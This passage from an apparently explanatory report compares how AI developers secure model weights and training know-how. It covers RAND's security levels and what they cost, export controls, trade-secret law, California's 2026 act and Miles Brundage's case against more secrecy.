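| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments; behavioural monitoring; no personal devices for research |
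| 4 | Most state operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Encrypted barriers between compartments; isolated networks; shielded rooms |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security clearances; no remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment |

The budgets describe outside attackers. An insider at level 3 may have far less money but already has access. RAND also makes a weaker claim for level 5 than for the other levels, since a company that reached it could only plausibly claim to stop most such attacks.

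A company can protect its weights and its methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. That choice doesn't necessarily mean the company underrates its know-how, but level 2 isn't designed to stop a determined insider, and the accused in all the court cases described earlier were insiders.

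The first two levels cost little and mostly follow ordinary good practice. At level 3, staff begin to notice the restrictions, as the company labels documents, controls screenshots and requires researchers to clear their desks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think leading developers could probably begin work on all three levels now, whatever threats they expect to face.

### What the top two levels would cost

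Under Level 4, researchers would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and get approval before publishing. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The company would search them as they left secure areas and require them to take holidays, partly so that anything odd they had been hiding might come to light while they were away.

Secure research areas would have no wireless internet, and staff could not bring in outside devices. The rooms would need soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. Level 4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. That would be a serious burden for a small company that relies on another developer's model, but a leading developer could run its own model inside the secure area.

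At level 5, staff could discuss the most sensitive methods only in approved buildings, on networks isolated from the outside world. They would need government clearance or an equivalent check, and some might have to live on site. The company would buy equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers, so a spy who compromised one supplier couldn't reach everything. The rules would apply without exception, even during a breakdown.

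Much of this takes years to prepare, and companies would need government help with some of it, particularly clearances and building approvals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise any company that may eventually need level 4 or 5 to start planning the buildings and staff checks early.

Compartments are central to all the higher levels. They limit what a spy can steal, but they also limit collaboration. Suppose 100 researchers can all discuss their work with one another, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. If the company divides them into five groups of 20 that may not share secrets, a spy in one group has access to only a fifth of the work, assuming the secrets are evenly spread. But the number of pairs who can talk freely falls by 81 per cent, to 950. Most of the lost conversations would have led to nothing, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would have been useful.

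AI research is especially difficult to divide into compartments. The best data mix may depend on the architecture, and a fault in a large training run may come from the data, the code or the chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the level 5 ban on anyone belonging to two top compartments particularly hard to follow.

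Anthropic's prototype isolated networks are partly meant to measure the effect on productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes them as part of a small imitation of the company's main workflows under extreme security. By October 2026 the company had put little effort into the corresponding physical security, and it gave no figure for the slowdown. Such a figure would help a good deal in deciding whether level 4 is worthwhile.

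### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The specialists RAND consulted agreed that it is essential to compartmentalize information, check staff and handle departures carefully. They also largely agreed on what belongs in the first two levels. Apart from the dispute over soundproofing and similar physical measures, they disagreed most about restrictions that would damage productivity and company culture.

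Both sides generally accepted that strict security would be very expensive and that it was necessary to stop theft by states. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the expense, which depends on how much damage a theft would do. An expert who thought a stolen method would stay valuable for years could reasonably support level 4, while one who expected rivals to find it within three months might prefer level 2.

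### Export controls

American law has also treated weights and know-how differently. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the first American rule to control exports of model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their weights were already public. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries.

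The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Even if the rule had been enforced, it would not have covered the weights of most Claude models released in 2026, because according to Kaplan those models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is below the threshold. The control on weights also didn't extend to training recipes, although better recipes are one reason developers can stay under the threshold.

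Older export rules do cover some know-how. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law can treat the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company may need a licence beforehand. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are permanent US residents or to lawfully published information.

Export controls would be a powerful way to restrict AI know-how if training methods were on the list of controlled technologies. The list includes technology for designing and making advanced chips, but it had no general entry for methods of training language models when the Commerce Department abandoned its rule on model weights. Adding one would be difficult because officials would have to define the methods precisely enough for companies to know when a conversation needed a licence, and because many of the researchers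 who developed those methods are foreign nationals.

Export rules also work best against companies that want to obey them, because thieves don't apply for licences. A control on training methods could still give prosecutors another charge, and it would stop a company from lawfully selling its methods to a foreign partner.

### Trade secrets and economic espionage

Trade-secret law protects know-how as much as it protects weights. The main statutes are the federal Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner sue in federal court. Their definition of a trade secret includes methods, code, formulas and technical designs, whether or not anyone has written them down. To qualify, the information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

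Companies have a legal reason to guard their know-how, because trade secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Ding's lawyers did not persuade the jury that Google's steps were inadequate, but a company that shared its training recipe freely among staff and contractors would have a weaker case.

The maximum prison sentence is ten years for theft of trade secrets and 15 for economic espionage, though Ding received less than one year. A separate 2022 law allows the government to impose sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, major thefts of American trade secrets. The State Department used nearly the same wording as that law when it imposed sanctions on Ding's company.

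These laws don't cover several of the main ways know-how spreads. A rival may lawfully discover a method for itself or work it out by studying a product it obtained honestly. It may also hire an engineer for their general skill. The 2016 act doesn't allow a judge to keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know. California, where most leading American developers are based, also refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

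The laws also help a company only if it has detected a theft and can prove it, which is harder for an idea than for a weight file. Even if the company wins its case, the thief still knows the method, and if the thief has published it, other people may be free to use it.

### Newer laws on AI safety

The newest rules again single out weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. Developers must also report the theft of weights to the state if it leads to death or injury. The act imposes no similar duty for training methods. It mentions trade secrets mainly to let companies remove them from the documents they publish.

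The European Union's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act, likewise concentrates on unreleased model parameters. OpenAI organised the security measures in its framework under almost the same headings as the code. Company frameworks may therefore emphasise weights partly because regulators ask about weights.

Anthropic's proposed framework would go further than California's act by counting the theft of weights as a critical incident whether or not anyone is hurt. That part of its definition doesn't cover stolen methods.

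| Rule | Weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule of January 2025, abandoned | Closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| Deemed-export rules | Only if the weights are a controlled technology | Chip technology, but no general entry for training methods in 2025 |
| Trade-secret and espionage laws | Covered if secret and valuable | Covered on the same terms |
| California's 2026 act | Companies must describe their security and report harmful thefts | Companies may withhold trade secrets |

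There are practical reasons for this pattern. An inspector can check where a weight file is and who can copy it. If a law required companies to secure their "important ideas", they would have to guess which ideas it covered and reveal those ideas to inspectors to show they were complying.

### The case against more secrecy

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues roughly that know-how might be very valuable and still not be worth much more protection. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, which he wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, he says he thinks protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too costly, because a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two.

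His main concern is that secrecy would slow research. He estimated that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that slowed its research by half to keep its secrets would soon fall behind. A company might also lose its lead if its restrictions drove its researchers to a rival. He also thinks it unrealistic to require security clearances for everyone at the leading American companies, because so many essential staff are not citizens.

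Smaller slowdowns also matter, because the lost progress accumulates. Suppose stricter secrecy ends leaks that had kept a rival two months closer, but slows the company's research by 10 per cent. The company gains two months once but loses 1.2 months of progress every year, so if the rival keeps up its own pace, the benefit is gone after 20 months. With a 2 per cent slowdown, the benefit lasts more than eight years. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why the measures in RAND's first two levels, which slow research less, are easier to defend than those in levels 4 and 5.

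Brundage would put the largest shared effort into protecting weights, partly for RAND's reason that few people need direct access to them. He compares this to guarding the cryptographic keys that secure internet traffic, which companies protect even though billions of people rely on them every day. He also accepts that some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting for a time.

Brundage focuses on weights because companies can protect them at a reasonable price, which doesn't show that know-how is less valuable. His one argument about value is that algorithmic secrets are useful only to someone with the chips to apply them, and governments can control chips. That argument is weak if a rival already has large data centres, and weaker still if training a leading model takes fewer than 10^26 operations.

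Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what AI companies are doing. When Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment, readers could no longer see much of the basis for METR's conclusions. Anthropic's policy relies partly on employees to object if a published risk report is misleading, but fewer employees are now guaranteed to see the complete version.

Independent reviewers can reduce this problem. Anthropic promises an outside review if it removes so much from a report on a highly capable model that readers can't judge the risk themselves. The reviewers would see nearly everything and publish their opinion, but they could not reveal details such as the model's architecture, cost or size. The public would have to trust the reviewers' judgement without seeing all the evidence.

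A company that keeps its methods secret loses the benefits of open publication. Other researchers can find mistakes in a published method, as the *DAPO* team did with DeepSeek's, and small laboratories can build on work they couldn't afford to repeat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share. They note that a technique for better medical reasoning has very different effects from one that makes weapons easier to build, and that experts disagree about whether spreading general improvements does more good than harm.

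Some know-how helps defenders more than thieves. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for well-documented public software that shows companies how to let staff work with a model without exposing its weights. If each developer kept its solution secret, every other company would have to solve the same problem again, and smaller ones might never manage it.
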